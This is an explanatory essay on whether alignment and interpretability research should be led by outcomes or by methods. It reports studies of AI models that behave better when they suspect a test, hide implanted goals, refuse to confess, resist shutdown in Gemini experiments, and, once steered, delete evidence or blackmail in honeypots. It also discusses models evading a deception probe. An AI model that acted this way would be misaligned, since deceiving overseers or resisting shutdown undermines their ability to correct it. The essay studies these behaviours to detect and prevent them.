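# Should alignment research be organised around outcomes or around specific technical methods?

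## What it means to organise research around an outcome or a method

Alignment research is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, even as they grow more capable. Much of it today studies large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. But researchers worry most about future systems capable enough to cause irreparable harm by pursuing a bad goal undetected. They want those systems to behave safely, an outcome they cannot yet observe.

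Waiting until the system exists removes only part of the difficulty. Its developers must still judge it by tests, and a model that recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough measure of this awareness in the company's Claude models, using a tool that translates a model's internal state into English. One test checked whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but the translations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share for training. The translations contain errors, so these figures are approximate. Even so, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if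 the model can tell the two apart.

Alignment researchers therefore have to guide their work by something other than the result they want, and they disagree about what that should be. Outcome-led researchers choose a problem or result first and accept any method that makes progress on it. Method-led researchers commit to developing one technique or theory and look for what it can explain or solve. When a method fails, an outcome-led researcher drops it and keeps working on the problem, while a method-led researcher repairs the method or applies it to another problem. Both may care equally about safety and use the same tools.

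A similar-sounding debate in AI training is whether to reward a model for reaching the right final answer (outcome rewards) or for each sound step along the way (process rewards). That debate has no direct bearing on how people should choose their research.

Other sciences debated this question long before alignment researchers did. In psychology, Robert Sternberg (2007) argued for problem-driven work, in which the question comes first and determines the methods. Eidlin (2011), in *The Method of Problems versus the Method of Topics*, made a related criticism of political science. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that inquiry begins when something is wrong with existing knowledge, and that collecting facts comes later. His argument only partly supports outcome-led research, because he was criticising scholars who have a topic, such as Balkan nationalism, but no question about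 it, and a scholar devoted to one method may have a very sharp question. He was also concerned with intellectual problems, meaning contradictions among beliefs, whereas preventing an AI system from deceiving its developers is a practical problem. On the other side, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald stressed a synergy between method and theory, and was wary of the contests between rival theories that draw researchers "like moths to a flame". If he is right about the synergy, a field that treats its methods as interchangeable may also lose some of its theory.

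### The tools in dispute

Alignment researchers have debated this question most fully in interpretability, the attempt to explain why neural networks behave as they do.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them before it produces any words. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these internal computations to explain the model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. This definition leaves room for research organised around either an outcome or a method. The paper also distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network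 into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. In concept-based work, they start from a human concept, such as truth or deception, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it.

Reverse engineering ran into trouble early because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations, such as whether the model is processing a true statement. Building one takes well-chosen examples of the property, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property and miss what drives behaviour.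 Steering vectors change behaviour directly. Researchers run the model on contrasting examples, such as an honest and a dishonest answer, take the difference between the two sets of activations, and add it to or subtract it from the model's activations as it writes.

To test a method, researchers need a case with a known answer. They often make one by training a model to have a particular flaw. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. Researchers also need a baseline, a simple existing method that the new one must beat. The baseline is often just talking to the model.

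Interpretability became the main subject of this dispute partly because its practitioners are strongly attached to looking inside the network, while many safety problems can also be tackled by methods that take less effort and never look inside. The dispute sharpened when a leading team, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, publicly changed course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explained why it had moved from ambitious interpretability, which aims to fully understand how a network works, to pragmatic interpretability, which researchers choose and judge by its results on safety-relevant tasks.

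### One problem, worked both ways

Suppose a model has a hidden goal. An outcome-led team would begin by asking the model about it. If the model denied having one, the team might try prefilling, which means forcing the reply to start with words like "My secret plan is" and letting the model continue. It might also have the model write the user's next message, since a model that has learned to hide a goal in its own replies sometimes reveals it when writing as someone else. It could train a probe or try a steering vector. If it had access to the training data, it could search there for whatever taught the model the goal. In an earlier test of this sort, Anthropic reports, the interpretability tools that succeeded did so by leading the investigator back to the training data. An outcome-led team would have no objection to that, since it would still have found the goal.

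Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to run this kind of comparison at scale. They chose 14 troubling behaviours, including quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. This produced 56 model organisms. An AI investigator could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

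With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a helper model to generate many varied prompts and collect the target's replies. This raised the success rate to 58.0% when the target continued raw text and to 51.6% when its replies were prefilled. Steering the model towards honesty did worse than chat alone, at 22.3%, partly because steered models admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

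Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. In one version of these models, the investigator spotted the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 of 16 with each of the two best prompting tools. The baseline matters here because the autoencoder looks effective compared with chatting but not compared with the prompting tools. An outcome-led team would use the prompting tools and move on to the next problem.

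An outcome-led team would not always have a better method to switch to. On the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The rule "use whatever works" gives little guidance in such cases, and a method-led researcher has the advantage.

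The tool behind the 16% figure above shows how such a researcher proceeds. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, began with the general aim of turning activations into readable text. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The other, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

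*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reasoning is that if the activation can be recovered from a description, the description must contain much of the same information. The formula does not require *z* to be true, or even readable, so the researchers had to encourage readability by other means. They started both copies off on text summaries and penalised drift away from ordinary language.

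Much of the work that followed examined the method itself. The researchers found that the descriptions grew more informative with training. They also asked how often the descriptions contained invented details, and whether they had any causal connection with what the model went on to write. To check the last point, they took a description suggesting that Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", rewrote it to suggest "mouse", and converted the change into a steering vector. The steering worked about half the time.

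The hidden goal comes in only after this. The target was a version of Claude with a single concealed motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic, investigators with the new tool found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Investigators without the tool found it less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. These figures can't be compared with the *AuditBench* percentages because the models and the criteria for success differ. The tool improved results in this test, but the success rate is still low for anyone who needs to know whether a particular model is safe.

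Work on activation oracles falls between the two styles. These are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed the technique for general use, then compared it with existing methods on four auditing tasks. In one, a model gives hints about a secret word that it has learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It matched or beat the best existing method of any kind on three of the four tasks. A method-led researcher would next ask whether further training can give the oracle blind spots for information an auditor needs, which is the subject of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). Sheshadri and colleagues instead treated the oracle as one tool among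 many. It was one of the two strongest tools that used the model's internals, but the best prompting tools still beat it.

### The result wanted and the result measured

None of these percentages is what alignment researchers ultimately want. Google DeepMind distinguishes between North Stars and proxy tasks. A North Star is a stepping-stone goal that would bring the safe arrival of advanced AI closer, such as being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. A proxy task is something researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards a North Star, such as finding a goal that colleagues have planted. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about how near the North Star is.

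Outcome-led research works on a proxy for its outcome and relies on an argument that the proxy resembles the real thing. Like method-led research, it does not observe the outcome itself. The argument can fail, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise diffusely during ordinary training. Any proxy that researchers pursue for long is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it.

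Method-led research usually also has its own measure, which is one step further from the outcome. For the natural language autoencoder, this is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructor recovers, where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means a perfect copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8. This number is precise and convenient to improve, but researchers need one argument to connect it to finding planted goals, and another to connect finding planted goals to finding the goals of a future system. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far to trust each of those arguments.

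### A project, a team, a funder and a field

The question of how to organise research also has a different answer depending on who is asking.

Tracking outcomes is fairly easy to justify for a single project, because stopping it loses little. Google DeepMind aims to learn within two weeks whether an exploratory direction shows promise, and recommends extending that period at most once if researchers haven't found a proxy task. The team acknowledges that some work, such as designing new network architectures, needs longer.

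A team's skills, code and habits take years to build, so it cannot replace them quickly. Google DeepMind advises picking problems where experience with model internals seems likely to help, then trying every method on them, starting with the simplest. This combines the two approaches, because the team's methods influence which problems it takes up and the outcome determines what it does next.

A funder can survive failures that would end a team. If a long-term method has a one in ten chance of succeeding, a researcher who devotes a career to it will probably have little to show. A funder who backs twenty independent efforts with those odds has about an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The true figure would be lower because researchers share assumptions and read one another's papers, so their efforts are not independent. The funder's difficulty is telling a slow team from a stuck one,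 usually with less technical knowledge than either.

No one directs the whole field, so its mix of approaches depends on researchers' separate decisions. Advice that suits each researcher individually can leave the field unbalanced. If every interpretability researcher turned to whatever works on current models, no one would be preparing for when it stops working. Google DeepMind's recommendation is about what the next researcher should work on, given what others are already doing. Its team agrees that some of the field should pursue basic science out of curiosity, but its members disagree about how much. A recommendation like this depends on how many researchers already work on each approach, and the team admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

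## The case for organising research around outcomes

The fullest statement of the outcome-led view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025. The team turned away from ambitious reverse engineering partly because the results, including its own, had been disappointing. Models had also begun to recognise tests, cheat on their tasks and show hints of scheming, so researchers could now study behaviour that had been hypothetical a few years before.

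In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, described two ways research can go wrong. A finding can be false, because it is very easy to fool yourself, or it can be true but useless. A test with a clear result guards against false findings. To guard against useless ones, researchers also need a reason to think the test is relevant to safety.

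### From a theory of change to a proxy task

The procedure starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. One theory of change is that developers should be able to catch an AI that is secretly scheming against them. That problem is too large for one project, so the researcher picks a part of it as a North Star, such as identifying hidden goals in future systems or detecting their lies.

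Each North Star needs a proxy task. For hidden goals, the task can be finding goals that researchers have planted. For lies, it could be catching today's models lying in natural situations, such as when a user asks whether they faked a test result. But researchers must first collect such cases and show that the models were being deceptive rather than confused. The team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples exist.

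Nanda says his team chooses projects by listing what might help AGI go well and keeping the problems that seem critical. It narrows these to the ones that suit interpretability researchers, then to the ones it can study on current models. The theory of change usually stays fixed during a project, but the proxy task is easy to replace.

The team's test, whether success on the task would change a researcher's mind about the North Star, is close to a likelihood ratio, though the team doesn't put it in terms of probability:

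P(success on the task | real progress) / P(success on the task | no real progress)

A method should be much more likely to succeed on a good proxy if it works on the real problem than if it doesn't. Suppose a lie detector only catches models that write something like "I should lie now". It will score well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies strategically. Success on that benchmark is likely whether or not the detector works against a capable liar, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the score is nearly worthless as evidence.

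Even a proxy the team likes can have this kind of weakness. In one well-known exercise with a planted goal, the investigators received a dataset that included the documents used to plant it. These were a small fraction of the dataset and obviously suspicious, so a sophisticated text search could solve the task. The team doubts that such a search would work on a goal that nobody had planted.

A proxy task can be a prediction as well as a benchmark, and it need not look relevant to safety. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, then removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The prediction should be about something outside interpretability, so showing that a vector makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than showing that a feature has a plausible label and some causal effect. The team wants to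 judge ambitious reverse engineering in the same way, and it had already cut back its own work on sparse autoencoders after testing them on tasks.

### Simple methods first

Once researchers have a task, they try the methods that take the least effort and might work, such as changing the prompt, steering, probing, prefilling, and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called this starting with "the simplest, dumbest technique". Researchers learn more per hour from a quick method, and every extra component adds settings to tune and places for bugs. They also tend not to use complicated techniques on the largest models, where experiments are slow and expensive.

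Whether a method counts as simple depends on the laboratory. A team that has already trained an elaborate interpretability tool can apply it in minutes, so it should treat the tool as a standard option.

The team recommends developing a new method only when the standard ones fail. The researcher then works out why they failed, designs an improvement, and compares it with them on the same task. The team says it would be delighted if reverse engineering produced a complex method that demonstrably worked, but it criticises researchers, itself included, for building complex methods before checking whether anyone needs them.

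This can look inconsistent with the advice to choose problems that suit interpretability, because a researcher may pick a problem that seems to need access to a model's internals and then solve it by asking the model a question. The team accepts that outcome because the researcher misjudged the problem and discovered the mistake by trying the easy method.

### Focused and exploratory projects

The team calls a project focused if it has its proxy task from the start. In one such project, which the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns from flawed training data. Their task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without altering the data. Several ideas failed before they succeeded by removing, during training, the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. The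 task stayed much the same throughout, although they changed datasets and methods.

An exploratory project starts from curiosity and ends with a task that tests what the researchers think they found. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which works through problems at length before answering, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered its approach. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at reconsidering too. Perhaps the extra training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

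The team set its two-week limit because this kind of exploration can go on indefinitely. The researcher fixes the period in advance and can ignore proxy tasks during it, but should stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end, they look for a task that the findings help with, preferably with someone from outside the project. They may design the task around the findings. If they can't think of one after a real effort, the team considers that a bad sign and advises dropping the approach, though not necessarily the problem.

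The team recommends exploring topics where a discovery is likely to be useful under several theories of change, such as troubling behaviour in deployed models. It advises against open-ended exploration of toy models, very small language models or model organisms, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier systems. It would still use a model organism to test a specific claim.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

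The team's main example comes from Anthropic. The team says that measured misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0% because the model had learned to recognise tests, and that suppressing this recognition with a steering vector revealed a rate of about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) supports a more modest claim.

The 0% comes from 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that gave the model an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time. But in more than 80% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

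To find out whether the suspicion was causing the good behaviour, the researchers tried to suppress it. They made a steering vector from two short prompts, one describing an AI undergoing a test and the other an AI talking to a user, and subtracted it at every token (roughly, every word):

*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(conversation)

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

Here *h* is an activation and *α* sets the strength of the steering. The researchers made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took another ten from sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fictional content and entities". All fourteen made the model mention testing less often. The most effective raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%. Most of the others led to rates between 1% and 5%, or to no misaligned actions.

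So the 8% is the highest of fourteen results, each from 100 prompts, and not an estimate of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to produce the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten randomly chosen features. This produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The control is weaker for the vectors made from prompts, because the researchers matched the random features in size only to the other autoencoder features.

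Two other explanations are harder to exclude. A vector for "this is a test" might also partly represent ethical behaviour, so subtracting it would directly weaken the model's ethics. Anthropic considers this less likely, since the prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour, but doesn't rule it out. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for models that misbehave without steering.

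The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model mentioned testing every time and never misbehaved, and steering raised misbehaviour to a few percent. In a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero even with steering. Even at its worst on the honeypots, the steered model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement and that the model had also become better behaved. Google DeepMind went further in its summary, saying that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment.

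The case also supports simple methods less strongly than the team suggests. The team says the best method was a vector made from a single pair of prompts, despite the field's heavy investment in sparse autoencoders. But in longer simulated audits that Anthropic also ran, at least two vectors increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts, and the other was an autoencoder feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content".

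Still, the example shows a benefit of outcome-led research. Anthropic's researchers got more information before release from a test that had stopped being very informative, although they say they don't understand the mechanism behind the effect. A project that required a full explanation first would not have produced that information in time for the release.

Steering was less informative on a later model. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, an outside researcher's commentary on Anthropic's reports, notes that steering also made Claude Opus 4.5 mention testing less but hardly changed how often it misbehaved. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots but stopped doing so for Claude Opus 4.5. Hua tentatively guesses that the newer model relied less on suspecting a test as a reminder to behave well. Alternatively, steering may have suppressed the model's remarks about testing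 without removing its suspicion.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's other main example did not involve looking inside the model. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down, which might indicate a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) investigated this in Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the team's own version of Palisade's environment.

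Gemini had to collect maths problems one at a time by running a command, then submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, it received a warning that running it again would shut it down. If it complied, it could not submit its answers. The team counted a model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem. Under this strict standard, a model that first looked around or tried to save its work was non-compliant, even if it never interfered with the shutdown.

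With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team told it beforehand that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply, compliance rose to 84%. In every remaining run, the researchers found that its reasoning included a need to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. The reasoning also often included speculation that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle.

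This suggested that Gemini had two conflicting instructions and that the prompt didn't make clear which took priority. The team rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and compliance rose to 100%. It stayed there when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. Gemini also always complied when they removed the conflict by sending the shutdown instruction only after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of these three versions.

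Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team acknowledges that more runs might produce failures. The rewritten prompt also made two changes at once. One was an instruction to keep requesting problems, added because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. That instruction may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

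Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when the team tried them, they worked less well than the team's prompts. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Resistance varied widely between models and depended strongly on how clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown. Both groups found that wording matters a great deal. The team concluded that this environment is too noisy to reveal whether a model has a mild preference for survival.

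One reader thought the team's post had missed the point, because people worry about shutdown resistance on the grounds that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and a capable system may work this out for itself. To this reader, Gemini appeared to be reasoning this way, and a firm instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover. A member of the team replied that wanting to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and was enough to explain the results.

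The team wanted to know whether an alarming behaviour had a benign explanation, so it could reasonably stop once the prompt experiments worked. Someone who wants to know how strong this kind of reasoning will become in more capable models has learned much less from them. Whether an outcome-led researcher can stop early therefore depends on the chosen North Star, and a poor choice can make an unfinished investigation look complete.

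### Tasks that check the work without guiding it

Jack Lindsey leads a team of five at Anthropic that did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a description of his approach that Google DeepMind wrote with his help, he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the search, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team takes an interesting question or behaviour and experiments freely until it understands what is happening.

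The steering work itself began as exploration, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. The model blackmailed people more. So the leading example in an argument for proxy tasks was an exploratory project, and setting a proxy task at the start could have done harm. A researcher who set out to maximise the rate of misbehaviour would eventually find a vector that simply made the model worse. The sensible target was to suppress the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and only observe how often it misbehaved. Even that target was too loose, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to any blackmail.

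Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent the character. They only then arrived at a testable question, which was whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate without reducing its abilities. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if they had insisted on a proxy task from the start.

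The team attributes Lindsey's success partly to good judgement about which leads to follow, and partly to early access to new frontier models and private training data, in which almost any investigation finds something. It expects few other researchers to have these advantages and recommends its stricter rules to everyone else. That is sensible practical advice, but it makes the case for proxy tasks depend on who is doing the research. Proxy tasks give inexperienced researchers a substitute for judgement, but experienced ones may lose something by adopting them too early.

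### Earlier arguments for measured results

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a related argument earlier in 2025. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he proposed that researchers should use their insights to solve a problem, even a toy one, that no one else can solve. Success is evidence that the insight is real and significant, since an illusory insight would be unlikely to give them an advantage.

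This standard is demanding because it defines success by comparison with other methods. The shutdown investigation would not meet it as a demonstration of interpretability, since anyone could have read Gemini's reasoning and edited the prompt. In a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argued that standard machine learning is the better tool for problems that researchers can readily detect from a model's behaviour, and that interpretability researchers should look for other problems. Google DeepMind agrees with Marks about validation but thinks it is incomplete. Solving a hard problem shows that an insight is true, but the insight may still be unimportant, so the team adds the North Star.

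Barez, Haklay and colleagues, who come from a wider group of institutions, reach a similar position. They argue that interpretability most needs a standard of evaluation, not new methods, and propose judging it by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a broader version of the argument in 2022, about AI safety as a whole. They noted that machine learning researchers had made progress on protein folding, poker and image generation despite an imperfect system of conferences and citations. They credited this partly to the researchers' practice of breaking distant goals into small, simplified problems that many people can work on, and measuring contributions objectively. They thought researchers could treat many safety problems in the same way.

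The argument's weak point is its comparison of alignment with protein structure prediction. Biologists can check a predicted structure against an experimentally determined one, which is very nearly what they want to know, but there is no comparable check for whether a future AI system will be honest. Machine learning researchers have been good at improving a score once they have one, but this is weaker evidence of how they will do on problems where choosing the score is the hard part.

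Hendrycks and Woodside also asked for a second measurement to show that a safety improvement was not a by-product of general progress, since work that makes models safer often makes them more capable too. Google DeepMind's procedure does not require this. Hendrycks and Woodside were also suspicious of asking how a piece of research directly reduces a specific risk, because accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes and indirect contributions, such as a better safety culture, would be excluded. Google DeepMind's theory of change leads to a similar question, although the team does accept indirect routes to impact, such as building datasets for others. People who agree that researchers should measure their results can therefore still disagree about whether each result should be traced to a specific risk.

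### What the argument assumes

Google DeepMind identifies two premises: that the main aim is for AGI to go well, and that the work should pay off within about ten years. The team thinks either premise alone is enough to support some of its approach.

Someone who rejects the first premise and mainly wants to understand neural networks has less use for North Stars and theories of change. The team would still want them to test their insights on objective tasks, because a scientist with no interest in safety can fool themselves just as easily.

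Much of the team's urgency comes from the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years, which it considers likely enough to deserve special attention. Someone who rejects the second premise, perhaps because they expect AGI to be decades away, has less reason to hurry. But the team argues that feedback would still matter if AGI were twenty years off, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and researchers move faster when they can check each one. It is sceptical of basic science without milestones.

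The procedure also needs future systems to resemble present ones somewhat, or no task on today's models could be a good proxy. The team expects the first dangerous systems to look broadly like current language models if they arrive soon. If those systems look very different, the team argues, nearly all experimental safety research would be less useful. It adds that much existing interpretability work already doesn't transfer well between kinds of model. This is a fair reply to someone proposing other experiments, but a weaker one to someone proposing theory that doesn't depend on a particular kind of system.

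### Quick wins and breakthroughs

One worry is that such a procedure produces quick wins instead of breakthroughs. The most important discoveries may come from undirected work whose value nobody could have predicted, and a researcher who must show results in two weeks will avoid the problems that lead to them. Richard Ngo goes further and argues that reasoning from theories of change itself steers people away from important science.

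The team says the worry might be correct, and its reply is mainly about the balance of the field. It believes curiosity-driven research attracts more people than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. But this is the team's impression of its colleagues, and a reader who thinks the field already favours short projects could use the same reasoning to recommend the opposite.

It also denies that the limit forces anyone to abandon hard problems. A researcher can spend two weeks on one approach, drop it, and try another on the same problem. They can also continue with the first approach if they have seen some progress or still have ideas, as long as they decide deliberately to do so. The team thinks persevering with a great idea is easy compared with knowing which ideas are great.

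That addresses the worry about hard problems better than the worry about slow methods. Some methods produce nothing useful until several parts work together, so a check every two weeks would show no progress for most of that time. The team's allowance for slower areas helps only if researchers can recognise such a method in advance. Otherwise they have to weigh the risk of wasting months against the risk of missing a discovery, and the team doesn't estimate either.

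### The team's work in 2026

In 2026 the team continued in the direction it had recommended. In informal updates, Joshua Engels and colleagues describe very simple AI agents that reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. They also report that, to their surprise, most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Their next update examined the natural remedy of filtering the examples.

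Engels, Nanda and two junior researchers, Daria Ivanova and Riya Tyagi, also worked on a set of tasks for testing methods, including tasks that involve predicting a model's future actions. The rest of the programme depends on this work more than on any other part, because a researcher who follows the team's advice must start with a good task.

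## The case for long commitment to one method

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, responded to Google DeepMind's announcement the same month. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, defends ambitious interpretability. He accepts that less ambitious methods can bring benefits sooner, but he worries about how long those benefits will last.

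### What full understanding would add

Gao compares fixing a faulty program with print statements, which show a few values per run, to fixing it with a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step. Print statements give an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture, while a debugger often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks the difference matters most when behaviour can't settle the question. For example, a scheming model and an honest one may act identically in every test.

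The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran into this difficulty because all the competing explanations of the result predicted more misbehaviour. A researcher who knew how the model arrived at its actions could tell the explanations apart. Still, the comparison with a debugger is optimistic, because a programmer reads a debugger's output alongside code that people wrote, while a neural network's weights come from training.

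Gao also distrusts techniques that work for unknown reasons. When someone fixes software by switching settings until the fault goes away, the fault may come back. A developer who understands why an alignment technique works has a better idea of which changes would break it, and may get some warning before it fails. Steering is again an example, since Hua could only guess why it worked so differently on Claude Opus 4.5.

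The same reasoning applies to systems that don't exist yet. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will outlast them. Google DeepMind's team expects the first dangerous systems to look broadly like today's if they come soon. His argument is weaker on that assumption but still has some force, because the technique behaved differently on those two Claude models even though they were closely related.

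Readers of Gao's essay added an argument about what happens once developers rely on a cheap signal. Suppose a probe gives each activation *h* a deception score *s*(*h*), and developers train the model to do its task while keeping the score low:

minimise *L*(task) + *λ s*(*h*)

Here *L*(task) is the model's error on its task and *λ* sets how much the score counts. Training can lower the score by making the model honest or by moving the deception into a form the probe can't detect, and nothing in the formula favours honesty. One reader argued that every method of this kind can only work up to a point, because using the signal encourages the model to hide. Developers can slow this down by using the signal to choose between approaches without training on it. Another reader thought even that was optimistic, since a capable AI might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to oversee.

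The reader who described the ceiling expects it to be higher for ambitious interpretability. Developers who understand what went wrong can correct the cause, so they have less need to suppress a signal. A detailed account of the mechanism may also be harder to evade. That last claim is a guess, because nobody has a full explanation of a capable model to test it on.

Richard Ngo's reply to Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) supports long commitment in a different way. Ngo objected to reasoning about new science through theories of change, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. If he is right, a method's lack of a clear use today is weak evidence against it. But the same could be true of any method, so his argument does little to help a researcher choose one.

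### Measuring understanding directly

Gao agrees with Google DeepMind that a field needs good feedback to stay healthy. He thinks ambitious interpretability already gets it from measures of understanding that don't require a safety task.

One measure tests a written explanation of when a feature should be active. A researcher predicts the feature's activity from the explanation alone, then replaces the real values in the network with the predicted ones. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

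Another measure tests circuits. A circuit is the set of parts that carries out a particular behaviour, and researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means disabling parts of the network. If *E* is the model's error on the task, a good circuit *C* should satisfy two conditions:

*E*(everything except *C* disabled) ≈ *E*(whole model)

*E*(only *C* disabled) ≫ *E*(whole model)

Meeting the first condition shows that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and meeting the second shows that it is necessary. A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is correct, the swap should not change the behaviour.

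According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker measures and tighten them over time. He takes the zero scores as evidence that the field has plenty of room to improve before it starts gaming its measures. However, a researcher who adopts a stricter test may get a result that looks no more impressive than an older one, which weakens the incentive to adopt it. To address this, Gao wants the field to value rigour more highly.

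None of this shows that better scores make AI safer, because researchers can use Gao's measures to check whether an explanation is true but not whether it was worth having. Google DeepMind's team would ask for a separate reason to believe that better scores improve safety, and Gao's reason is the arguments above.

### From 26 attention heads to twelve nodes

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison between his team's work and a well-known study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). That study examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains.

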